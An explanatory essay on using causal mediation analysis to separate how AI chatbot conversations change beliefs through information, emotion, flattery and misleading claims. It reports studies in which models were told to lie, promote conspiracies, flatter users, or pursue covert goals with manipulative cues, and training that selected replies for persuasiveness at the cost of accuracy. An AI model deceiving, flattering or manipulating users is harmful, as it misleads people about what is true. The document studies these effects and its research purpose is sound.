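# Mediation analysis of belief change in conversations with AI: telling information from emotion, flattery and misleading claims

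## A conversation, a changed belief and the routes between them

Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for dividing the effect of a cause into the parts that pass through different intermediate steps. Epidemiologists, psychologists and political scientists use it when they know that a treatment works and want to know how. The same question arises about conversations with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Experiments have found that one short conversation can move people's beliefs by an average of ten points or more on a hundred-point scale. A person whose belief moved may have learned something true. She may also have been frightened, been flattered, or believed a statistic that the model made up. Researchers can use mediation analysis to try to estimate how much of the movement came by each route.

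In a simple experiment, a person reads the claim "Wood-burning stoves are a serious danger to the health of the people who live with them" and rates it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A coin toss then decides whether she talks for ten minutes to a chatbot that argues for the claim or to a neutral one that chats about travel. Afterwards she rates the claim again.

The stove experiment is invented, but researchers have run many like it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used the design in the opposite direction, with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory the participant believed. In their second study, participants' average belief fell by 14.6 points after that conversation, from 80.5 to 65.9. The control group talked with an AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs, and their belief in their conspiracy theory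 fell by 1.4 points.

That small drop is why the study needed a control group. The researchers had kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher, and people selected for a high first score tend to score a little lower the second time, whatever happens in between. A neutral conversation also controls for any effect of simply chatting with a machine. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how language models influence views on policy proposals, used a chat about travel as its control for this reason. Six of its twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, so just talking to one could have changed people's views on those topics.

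### Treatment, mediator, outcome

The treatment is what the experimenter assigns at random, here the chatbot. The outcome is the second rating. A mediator is a variable that the treatment changes and that may in turn change the outcome. One candidate is how anxious the person feels, which the experimenter could measure with a few questions between the conversation and the second rating. Other candidates are whether the person accepts a particular factual claim, true or false, and how clever or caring they feel after some praise.

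A political-science experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay has the same structure. *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) uses it as a running example. Participants read a news story about an immigrant, reported how anxious they felt, and then gave their opinion on immigration. Threatening stories about Latino immigrants raised both anxiety and opposition to immigration, and the researchers concluded that the anxiety had helped produce the opposition.

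Baron and Kenny (1986) complained in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* that their fellow psychologists confused mediators with moderators. A moderator is a variable on which the size or direction of an effect depends, such as trust in AI measured before the conversation. When Costello and colleagues pooled their second study with two earlier experiments, each extra point on a seven-point trust scale was associated with an effect about 2.1 points larger. Trust that grows during the conversation could be a mediator, but trust measured beforehand cannot, because the conversation can't have changed an answer people gave before it started.

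A causal graph represents these relations with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The smallest useful graph of the stove experiment has arrows from chatbot to anxiety, from anxiety to belief, and from chatbot straight to belief. The last arrow is "direct" only in the sense that it combines every route for which the graph has no node. Adding a node for flattery would move part of that effect to a new path. Each missing arrow is a claim that one variable does not directly affect another. No arrow points into the treatment, because nothing about the person influenced the coin flip that assigned it. Anxiety was not assigned by the coin flip, so it may share causes with belief. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, represent such shared causes with a broken two-headed arrow between mediator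 and outcome.

### What the coin toss gives

A potential outcome is the belief a person would hold under a given treatment and a given value of the mediator, whether or not anyone observes it. Suppose we could see both versions of the afternoon for four people, each with the anxiety the conversation would naturally produce in them.

| Person | Belief after the arguing chatbot | Belief after the neutral chatbot | Effect on that person |
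|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| D | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| Average | 65 | 55 | 10 |

In reality each row has a hole in it. Person A talks to one chatbot, and her belief after the other one remains unknown for good, so nobody can calculate the effect on her. The average in the last column is within reach all the same. It is the total effect, the average difference in belief between treatment and control through all paths together:

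Total effect = E[ Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) ]

Here 1 stands for the arguing chatbot and 0 for the neutral one. M(1) is the anxiety a person would feel after talking to the arguing chatbot, and Y(1, M(1)) is the belief she would hold after talking to that chatbot and feeling that anxiety. M(0) and Y(0, M(0)) are the corresponding anxiety and belief for the neutral chatbot, and E is the average over everyone.

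Randomisation makes it possible to estimate this average from incomplete data. There are six ways to send two of the four people to each chatbot. If the experimenter subtracts the average belief of the neutral group from that of the other group, two of the six splits give the correct answer of 10, two give −12.5 and two give 32.5. A single split can therefore be badly misleading, but the six results average exactly 10, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased. With hundreds of people in each group, splits that give very wrong answers become rare, and the estimate is usually close to the truth. Subtracting each person's first rating, or adjusting for it in a regression, removes much of the noise caused by differences in starting beliefs without changing the quantity being estimated.

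For this argument, Imai and colleagues assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, that people receive the treatment they were assigned, and that no data are missing. The last assumption fails in most online studies. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, about 5 per cent of the people assigned to the debunking conversation left before the final rating, against 2.4 per cent in the control group. People who quit the debunking conversation may well be the ones the chatbot was failing to persuade. The researchers therefore included the dropouts from every group in the analysis and assumed that their beliefs had not changed. The debunking conversation still lowered belief by 12.5 points relative to control, which suggests that dropout explains little of the result.

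The total effect does not separate the routes, because its formula contains the mediator only at the value it takes with each chatbot, so anxiety and everything else change together. Critics have long objected that experiments give a black-box view of causation for this reason, and mediation analysis developed in response. Baron and Kenny's method, which became standard in psychology, uses three regressions, and the effect of the treatment should shrink once the mediator enters the equation. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, restated the question in terms of what would have happened to the same person under other conditions, and proved that randomising the exposure alone cannot separate direct from indirect effects. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, then gave definitions that also hold in nonlinear models and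 extended them to effects along any chosen set of paths.

### The same ten points by different routes

Two versions of the arguing chatbot could each have a total effect of ten points and be indistinguishable in the data. The first explains what wood smoke contains, gives concentrations measured in ordinary living rooms, and answers questions about them. The second tells people that anyone as perceptive as they are must already have seen through the stove industry.

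Most people would still say that the second chatbot did something wrong, partly because its method would work equally well for a false claim. If stoves were harmless, an honest version of the first chatbot would have little evidence to offer and would change beliefs less, but the second chatbot's compliments would be just as pleasant. This should concern even someone who cares only whether people end up believing true things, because the operator can later give the same chatbot a different claim, which may be false.

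The two chatbots are caricatures, but a real experiment comes close to the comparison. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for it or against it and was allowed to lie. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size was well within chance. An AI fact-checker with web access classed 26.5 per cent of the checkable claims as false when the model promoted the theory, and 11.8 per cent when it debunked it. With ordinary GPT-4o, the shifts in belief were again similar, at 11.9 and 12.9 points, but the shares of claims classed as false differed more,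 at 22.8 and 4.5 per cent.

These experiments had no neutral arm because earlier work with the same procedure had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated. Random assignment therefore establishes only the difference between the two groups, about 26 points in the first experiment. Dividing that difference into upward and downward movement requires assuming that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. That assumption seems fair given the 1.4-point drift in *Just the Facts*, and only a much larger drift would make the upward and downward effects very unequal.

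Asking the participants would not have exposed the difference either. They rated the conspiracy-promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's, and said it told them more that was new to them. Debunking moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7 per cent that far, a contrast that the averages conceal. Equal total effects therefore need not mean equal effects on individuals, but we can infer little from this difference in spread about how the model achieved either result.

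*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tests the effects of flattery. In one experiment, people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either affirmed their conduct or did not. The published version, which covers three experiments and 2,405 people, reports that even one conversation with the affirming model made participants more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted and preferred that model.

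*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain through a one-sided presentation of facts, whereas validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot designed to flatter can thus change minds mainly by leaving facts out, though praise may be what changes them in some settings. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer the mediator from the name of the treatment.

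### Rewarding some routes and not others

The distinction matters in practice because developers can train a model on the total effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did so deliberately in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in experiments with nearly 77,000 people. They trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would shift a person's opinion, generated at least twelve candidate replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. For open-source models, this added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect. Across the study, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Nobody had asked for falsehoods, but the selection rule chose replies for their predicted effect on opinion, regardless of how they produced it.

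A path-specific objective is a training objective that rewards an agent only for effects that do not pass through a protected part of the world. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and called the protected part the delicate state. Designers would struggle to write a good reward for a delicate state, and an agent could easily manipulate it. One of the paper's examples is a person's political beliefs. Few people would want a company to specify which political beliefs its recommendation system should encourage, but a system rewarded for clicks may get more clicks by changing users' beliefs.

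Farquhar and colleagues calculate the reward as though the delicate state had developed as it would have under some default action. The agent then gains no reward by influencing that state. In the stove experiment, the designer might treat the person's anxiety as the delicate state and the neutral chat about travel as the default. The arguing chatbot would be rewarded for the belief a person would reach if she heard its arguments but felt only as anxious as she would have after the neutral chat. It might still frighten some people as a side effect, but it would have no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues accept such side effects only where the delicate state is stable, meaning that influence the agent has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, since most people can think critically while being influenced in many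 directions.

A designer who wanted to use such an objective would need to know how much of the effect each route carries, both before and after training. Before training, this helps the designer choose which route to guard against, since guarding against anxiety achieves little if flattery carries most of the effect. After training, it shows whether the guarded route still carries any of the effect. Suppose the stove chatbot's total effect falls from ten points to seven. The chatbot may have stopped frightening people, or it may have become worse at explaining what is in the smoke, and the average ratings would be the same in both cases.

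## What counts as information, emotion, flattery and misleading claims

Researchers have to measure fright and explanation separately to find out whether the stove chatbot has stopped frightening people or has become worse at explaining. Both words are ambiguous. "Fright", for example, could mean alarming sentences in the transcript or anxiety in the reader, and the two can account for different shares of the same effect.

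### From instruction to belief

A persuasive conversation has four steps. Someone instructs the model, for example, to argue that wood-burning stoves are dangerous. The model writes messages with features such as many factual claims, vivid descriptions of asthma attacks, or compliments. These messages may change the user's state by leading her to accept a claim, grow anxious or feel appreciated. Her new state may then change what she believes about stoves.

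Changing a model's instructions may not change its messages much. Hackenburg and colleagues told one large open-source model, Llama 3.1-405B, to persuade people with fabricated information. Compared with an ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, and it did not make the model significantly more persuasive. Because the share rose so little, we can learn little from this result about whether inaccurate claims persuade people.

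We also can't infer the user's state from the messages alone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, for both human and AI persuaders. The researchers treated participants' sense of how much information they had received as a separate variable. They were right to do so, because a reader can skim twenty claims and accept one.

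The difference matters most for flattery. Suppose the stove chatbot's compliments raise a user's belief by three points, two because she feels flattered and one because the compliments make the chatbot seem attentive, and its patient replies add another two points by also making her feel flattered. The effect through flattering sentences is then three points and the effect through feeling flattered is four, with two points counted in both. A developer who plans to edit out the compliments needs to know the three-point effect, while one who wants to protect the user's state of mind, perhaps by using a path-specific objective, needs to know the four-point effect.

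### Four mediators

The definitions below treat each mediator as a state of the user, listed in the last column. Each path is the part of the total effect that passes through that state.

| Path | What may start it | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Accurate claims and sound explanations | Acceptance of an accurate claim, so far as it would still support the conclusion in its proper context |
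| Misleading claims | False statements, or true ones that give a false picture | Acceptance of a false statement, or of a false impression created by true ones |
| Emotion | Alarming or moving language, but also plain facts | A feeling about the subject, such as anxiety or anger |
| Flattery | Praise, or agreement with the user | The feeling that the chatbot thinks well of her or her opinions |

The total effect also includes influences outside these paths. A person may defer to a machine because it writes fluently, or give the answer she thinks the researchers want. These influences are part of the direct effect.

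The definitions here don't depend on the model's intentions, because someone who believes an invented statistic is in the same state whether the model made it up to win the argument or by mistake. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reserves the word "deception" for deliberately causing false beliefs, which is a sensible way to judge a model's conduct.

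True claims can mislead as well as false ones. The taxonomy in *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes fabrication from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", such as quoting someone accurately but out of context. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for distortion in factually grounded messages, draws on psychological research into "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression.

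### True examples and false confidence

Suppose the stove chatbot cites real studies that found harm but leaves out the ones that found none. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how this kind of selection affects a perfectly rational person who does not know about it.

Such a person gives each hypothesis h a probability. When she sees a piece of data d, she updates by Bayes' rule:

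p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

She multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the data would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the data are a fair sample of the world, repeating this leads her towards the hypothesis that predicts the world best. A sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with its user, instead draws its examples from p(d | h*), the distribution of data one would expect if her stated hypothesis, h*, were true.

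For example, suppose that 80 per cent of studies would find harm if stoves were dangerous and 20 per cent would if they were harmless, and that a user thinks the two equally likely. She happens to say "dangerous", so the chatbot picks a study as though that were true, which gives an 80 per cent chance that the study finds harm. If it does, her belief that stoves are dangerous rises to 80 per cent. Otherwise it falls to 20 per cent. On average she ends at 68 per cent. A user who also started at 50 per cent but happened to say "harmless" would end, on average, at 32 per cent. If equal numbers of people give each answer, average belief stays at 50 per cent whether or not stoves are dangerous.

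Batista and Griffiths prove the general version. If people state hypotheses in proportion to how probable they find them, the average belief after the conversation equals the average before it, so the group gets no closer to the truth. But each person grows more confident in the hypothesis she first stated as she sees more examples. The proof assumes only that the chatbot's examples are representative, so the result doesn't depend on vanity or wishful thinking.

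They then tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Over two further rounds, a chatbot gave them new sequences. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". One version of the chatbot was instructed to offer sequences that fitted both the guess and the true rule, such as 8, 10, 12. Another offered sequences that fitted the true rule but contradicted the guess, such as 2, 8, 14, and a third gave random even numbers.

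With examples that fitted their guesses, 8.4 per cent of people found the rule and average confidence rose by 9.5 points. With random even numbers, 29.5 per cent found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people dropped out of the random group before the last confidence rating (16.1 against 1.8 per cent), but that could not explain the 66-point gap in confidence. With examples chosen to break the guess, 14.1 per cent found the rule, which was not reliably better than 8.4 per cent, although confidence fell by 20.6 points. An ordinary chatbot with no instructions about which sequences to choose did about as badly as the confirming one. With it, 5.9 per cent found the rule and confidence rose by 5.4 points.

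A fifth version had instructions to praise people's thinking, but none about which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8 per cent found the rule. Batista and Griffiths report no test of this figure against the ordinary chatbot's, but it doesn't suggest that praise alone kept people from finding the rule. The choice of examples was enough to make people overconfident.

A fact-checker would have passed every confirming sequence. The participants mistakenly treated the sequences as typical, which is why the definition of information above refers to context. Suppose a true statistic about stoves raises belief by eight points on its own, but by only three when people also see the studies the chatbot left out. Three points then belong to the information path and five to the misleading one. Researchers still have to decide which missing studies are relevant, and they may disagree.

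Work on more realistic conversations supports the same conclusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated a chatbot that could state only truths but chose whichever most supported the user's view. Runaway false certainty was less common than with a chatbot that could invent things, but it still increased with sycophancy. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), models instructed to use accurate information persuaded fewer people of conspiracy theories, but belief still rose somewhat. The researchers distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion, and suspect the two are only weakly related.

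### Warranted fear, useful praise and lucky falsehoods

An accurate account of what smoke does to a child's lungs may make a parent anxious, and with good reason. Since the mediator is her anxiety, its effect on her belief is part of the emotional path, even though a fact caused it. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an appeal to fear only where the model exaggerates or invents a danger. A designer who objects only to excessive fear could similarly limit the mediator to the anxiety a person feels beyond what the same facts would cause in plain words. Comparing two chatbots that present identical facts in different wording would help to estimate this extra anxiety.

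Even warranted fear can distort judgement. A parent may raise her estimate of the danger once because of the evidence and again because she feels afraid, so she counts the same evidence twice. But fear may also make her read the evidence more carefully. The emotional path can include both effects, so we can't tell from its size alone how much of it was harmful.

Praise can indirectly lead to knowledge. A compliment makes a person feel appreciated, so she trusts the chatbot more and believes an accurate figure about smoke particles that she would otherwise have dismissed. This is plausible because, in the earlier experiments on sycophancy, people trusted the affirming models more and, as Batista and Griffiths note, rated them less biased. The change in belief depends on both the feeling of being appreciated and the acceptance of an accurate claim, and would disappear without either. An analyst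 may therefore include it in the flattery path or the information path, but including it in both and adding them together would count it twice.

A false claim can also lead to a true belief. If the chatbot says that stoves kill one owner in ten, and a user concludes that they are bad for her health, her conclusion may be right although the figure is absurd. The effect still belongs to the misleading path, because the definition depends on the claim she accepted, not on whether her conclusion is true. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, models that argued against conspiracy theories also made some false claims. Even when the conclusion is right, the user keeps the false claim, may apply it elsewhere, and may abandon the conclusion when she learns that its support was invented.

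### How researchers measure the mediators

The most developed method checks the claims in the messages one by one. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o list every checkable claim in their conversations, 466,769 in all, and used a version with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers also counted and rated the claims in 198 of the messages. Their counts correlated with the model's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84.

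Those correlations are probably higher than they would be for ordinary messages. The researchers picked the 198 messages to range evenly from no claims to ten and from wholly false to wholly accurate, and raters agree more easily on how to rank messages that are very different. A checker that was too generous to every claim by the same amount could also produce a high correlation.

A more serious problem for the misleading path is that checking claims one at a time cannot reveal a misleading selection of them. After adjusting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. This is some evidence that false statements are not especially persuasive, but the analysis counts a slanted choice of true statements as accurate information.

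Researchers can find out what the reader took in by asking which claims she remembers and how likely she thinks each is to be true. What she remembers is a poor measure of what influenced her, because she may remember the conclusion and forget the figure that supported it. Acceptance is closer to the definition but hard to measure in the control group, because asking people whether they accept a claim about smoke particles means telling them the claim. A person who already believes that stoves are dangerous will also find any claim to that effect more plausible, so the reader's acceptance may result from her change in belief.

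Researchers also have to ask people about anxiety and felt validation. If they ask before the final belief rating, they draw attention to the feeling and may change its influence. If they ask afterwards, the answers may reflect the new belief. Akbulut and colleagues asked afterwards whether the chatbot had engaged with what participants said and whether its main priority had been to help them decide. A person could agree with both statements without feeling flattered. In conversations about public policy, participants also gave the chatbot an average of 3.70 out of 5 for a "balanced and objective perspective", though it had a secret instruction to argue for one side. When it was also instructed to use manipulative techniques, the average was 3.50.

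Coding the transcripts avoids intrusive questions, but it measures the messages and not the user. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, scored the emotional tone of Italian conversations from their wording. A calm description of lung cancer could score high for fear without frightening the reader. They also machine-translated the messages into English and used a classifier to find logical fallacies. The classifier gave each type of fallacy a probability, and they counted a fallacy as present if its probability was above a threshold of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the type. They report fallacies in about one in six messages, for both people and models, but different thresholds would have given a different rate.

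Other teams use a language model as the judge, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) develops a taxonomy for coding the sales strategies of shopping chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge in unusual detail. It agreed with experts' labels 94.8 per cent of the time on clear examples, but matched human labels only 57.3 per cent of the time on a harder set of messages that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. For a small sample of the harder set, they also measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. The judge's accuracy on a whole transcript should be better than 57 per cent, because the harder set contained no obvious negatives. But experts and laypeople agreed no better than chance, so part of the problem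 is how the cue is defined.

### What random error does to a path

Mistakes in measuring a mediator can bias the results as well as make them less precise. Suppose the arguing chatbot raises anxiety by 4 points, and each point of anxiety raises belief in the danger of stoves by 1.5 points. Anxiety then accounts for 6 points of the increase in belief, and other routes account for 4, so the total effect is 10. Now suppose the questionnaire gives each person an anxiety score that is 2 points too high or too low, with equal probability.

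| Chatbot | True anxiety | Measured anxiety | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 0 or 4 | 50 |
| Neutral | 6 | 4 or 8 | 56 |
| Arguing | 6 | 4 or 8 | 60 |
| Arguing | 10 | 8 or 12 | 66 |

Each row stands for the same number of people. In the neutral group, everyone who scores 0 has a belief of 50 and everyone who scores 8 has a belief of 56. Half of those who score 4 have a belief of 50 and half have a belief of 56, so their average is 53. Belief appears to rise by 6 points over 8 points of measured anxiety, or 0.75 per point, which is half the true slope. The slope is the same in the arguing group.

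The average difference in anxiety between the groups is still 4, because the errors cancel out. The analyst multiplies 4 by 0.75 and concludes that anxiety accounts for 3 points. The other 3 are wrongly counted in the direct effect, which appears to be 7. The table shows the same 7-point difference without a regression. Among people who score 4, average belief is 53 after the neutral chatbot and 60 after the arguing one. They have the same score, but those who talked to the arguing chatbot were really more anxious.

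In general, for a linear model with no interaction between chatbot and anxiety:

Estimated path through anxiety = λ × a × b

Estimated direct effect = c + (1 − λ) × a × b

Here a is the chatbot's effect on anxiety, b is the effect of one point of anxiety on belief, and c is the true direct effect. The reliability λ is the share of the variation in measured anxiety within each group that comes from real differences between people, which is one half in the example. The formulas assume that nothing else distorts the relation between anxiety and belief, and that the measurement errors are unrelated to the chatbot, the person's true anxiety and her belief. Errors related to any of these three can make the estimate too high or too low. For example, if people whose beliefs have changed tend to remember being more anxious than they were, the effect through anxiety may look larger than it is.

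Comparing paths is risky when some mediators are measured better than others. A researcher might measure information by counting claims with a well-tested procedure, but measure flattery with one vague question. Information would then look more important even if both paths carried the same share of the effect. If the mediators are correlated, the analysis can also attribute part of the badly measured one's effect to the better measured one.

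Researchers can reduce random error by averaging the answers to several questions about the same feeling, or they can estimate the reliability of the answers and correct for it. Hackenburg and colleagues corrected for a related problem in their study of claims by comparing averages for eight persuasion prompts with a statistical model that allowed for the uncertainty in each average. They estimated that each additional claim went with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The correction deals with chance variation in the averages but would not remove a consistent bias in how GPT-4o counts claims.

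### Manipulative cues and their effects

In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues asked whether counting manipulative messages can substitute for measuring their influence. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to discuss public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, the model had a covert goal and was explicitly told to use manipulative cues. In another, it had the covert goal but was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

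The judge looked for eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make people distrust the institutions around them, but not flattery. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's responses contained at least one cue when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent without them.

This large difference in cues had no detectable effect on belief. Among people who started on the opposite side, about 49 per cent crossed the midpoint of the scale after talking to the model given manipulative instructions, 46 per cent after talking to the other model, and 31 per cent after reading the cards. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two models runs from −2 to 10 percentage points, so the cues may have had a modest effect that the study could not detect.

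The instructions did affect outcomes in health and finance. In the health conversations, about 55 per cent of people switched their preferred supplement after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, against 41 per cent with the other model. In finance, the model with manipulative instructions more often strengthened the preference people already had. But the researchers coded cues only in the policy conversations, where they had validated the judge, so nobody knows whether cues explain these differences. The finding that the frequency of cues does not predict success therefore comes mainly from the policy conversations, one of the three subjects studied.

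Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual policy conversations. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had disparaged some group or cast doubt on institutions. These correlations are not corrected for the number of comparisons, and errors by the judge would tend to weaken them. The experiment also did not assign cues at random. The model may have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting its arguments. Appeals to fear would then be correlated with failure to persuade, even if each one made the person slightly more likely to change her mind.

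## Direct, indirect and controlled effects

Suppose researchers had solved all of these problems and knew who felt flattered by the stove chatbot and how much that feeling changes what people believe. They could still disagree about how much of the chatbot's effect "came through flattery", because the phrase has more than one meaning. In the example that follows, the correct share is 31, 10 or 39 per cent, depending on the meaning.

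Let M be 1 if a person feels flattered by her chatbot and 0 if she does not. Let Y be the change in her belief between the first rating and the second. The average change depends on both the chatbot and the feeling:

| | Does not feel flattered | Feels flattered |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 0 | 2 |
| Arguing chatbot | 6 | 12 |

Feeling flattered adds two points after a chat about travel, perhaps because people in a good mood agree more readily. The arguments add six points for people who don't feel flattered. People who get the arguments and feel flattered move by twelve points, four more than the sum of the two separate effects. The extra four points are an interaction, which might arise because people who feel appreciated take the arguments more seriously.

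The neutral chatbot makes 20 per cent of people feel flattered, and the arguing chatbot makes 70 per cent feel flattered. We assume for now that the people who feel flattered respond to arguments and compliments in the same way as everyone else. The average change after the arguing chatbot is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 12 = 10.2 points. After the neutral chatbot, it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, so the total effect is 9.8 points.

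### Natural effects

The natural indirect effect is the change in outcome when the mediator moves from its control value to its treatment value and the treatment stays the same. The natural direct effect is the change in outcome when the treatment changes and the mediator keeps the value it would have had under one treatment status. In symbols:

NIE(t) = E[ Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0)) ]

NDE(t) = E[ Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t)) ]

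NIE(1) is how much less this chatbot would have changed people's beliefs if it had flattered them no more than the neutral one does. NDE(0) is how much it would still have changed their beliefs in that case.

Both questions combine one chatbot's arguments with the other's flattery. If people heard the arguing chatbot but only 20 per cent felt flattered, the average change would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.2 points. If they heard the neutral chatbot and 70 per cent felt flattered, it would be 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points.

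| | Flattery as after the neutral chatbot | Flattery as after the arguing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Arguing chatbot | 7.2 | 10.2 |

The indirect effect is the difference between two numbers in the same row. It is 3.0 points with the arguing chatbot and 1.0 with the neutral one. The direct effect is the difference between two numbers in the same column. It is 6.8 or 8.8 points, depending on the column.

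Dividing the total effect means going from 0.4 to 10.2 in two steps. Changing the chatbot first adds 6.8 points, and changing the flattery then adds 3.0. Changing the flattery first adds 1.0, and changing the chatbot then adds 8.8. Either order gives a total of 9.8, but the two second steps, 3.0 and 8.8, add up to 11.8 because both include the interaction. Pearl defined both natural effects with the control condition as the reference, which here gives 1.0 and 6.8. These add up to 7.8, and he showed that they sum to the total in linear models but not in general. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, use the older names "pure" for 1.0 and 6.8, and "total" for 3.0 and 8.8.

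The experimenter can observe only two of the four averages, 0.4 and 10.2. The 7.2 is the average of Y(1, M(0)), the change in belief of a person who talked to the arguing chatbot but felt only as flattered as the neutral one would have made her feel. If she talks to the arguing chatbot, the experimenter doesn't learn her M(0), and if she talks to the neutral one, the experimenter learns M(0) but not how she would have responded to the arguments. Some people would feel equally flattered by either chatbot, and for them Y(1, M(0)) equals the change the experimenter records after the arguing chatbot, but the experimenter can't tell who they are.

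Random assignment gets around this problem for the total effect, but the average of Y(1, M(0)) can't be observed in any group, because nobody talks to one chatbot and has the feelings the other would have caused. Imai and colleagues therefore describe identifying causal mechanisms as a more severe problem than the ordinary one of identifying causal effects.

### Controlled and eliminated effects

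The controlled direct effect avoids this combination by giving everyone the same chosen value of the mediator, m:

CDE(m) = E[ Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) ]

With m = 0, the controlled direct effect is how much the chatbot's arguments would change belief if nobody felt flattered, which is 6 − 0 = 6.0 points. If everyone felt flattered, the effect would be 12 − 2 = 10.0 points. An experimenter who could randomly assign both the chatbot and the feeling of being flattered could estimate either effect directly.

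The eliminated effect is the total effect minus the controlled direct effect. If nobody felt flattered, 9.8 − 6.0 = 3.8 points of the chatbot's effect would disappear. The eliminated effect depends heavily on the value at which the mediator is fixed. If everyone felt flattered, it would be 9.8 − 10.0 = −0.2 points, because the difference between the chatbots would grow slightly.

A finer division shows where the competing figures come from. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives the formulas for a four-way decomposition of the total effect, which separates mediation from interaction. In the stove example, the four parts are:

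| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect, with nobody flattered | 6 − 0 | 6.0 |
| Reference interaction | 4 × 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mediated interaction | 4 × (0.7 − 0.2) | 2.0 |
| Pure indirect effect | 2 × (0.7 − 0.2) | 1.0 |

The pure indirect effect is the two points that flattery adds without any arguments, multiplied by the extra 50 per cent of people who feel flattered because of the arguing chatbot. The arguments also work four points better on these extra people, which gives the mediated interaction. The reference interaction comes from the 20 per cent who would feel flattered even by the neutral chatbot, because the arguments work better on them too.

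Counting only the pure indirect effect attributes 1.0 point to flattery. Adding the mediated interaction raises this to 3.0, and adding the reference interaction raises it to 3.8. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, note that statistical analysts often treat the mediated interaction as a nuisance. In this example it makes up 2.0 of the 3.0 points in the larger indirect effect, so ignoring it would hide most of what flattery does alongside the arguments.

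The eliminated effect can be positive even when nothing passes through the mediator. Suppose only 20 per cent of people felt flattered by the arguing chatbot, and the same people felt flattered by the neutral one. The natural indirect effect would be zero, but the total effect would be 6.8 points and the eliminated effect 0.8. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* goes further, stating that the difference between the total and controlled effects has no meaningful causal interpretation when the treatment and the mediator interact. That is right if "meaningful" means that the difference is an indirect effect. But the 0.8 is still a correct prediction of how much smaller the difference between the two chatbots would be if nobody felt flattered.

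### Blame for the past and rules for the future

The natural indirect effect with the arguing chatbot, 3.0 points, is usually the best measure of how much flattery contributed to a change that has already happened. The people involved heard the arguments, so the comparison should keep those arguments and change only the flattery. The 1.0-point effect applies to people who heard no arguments.

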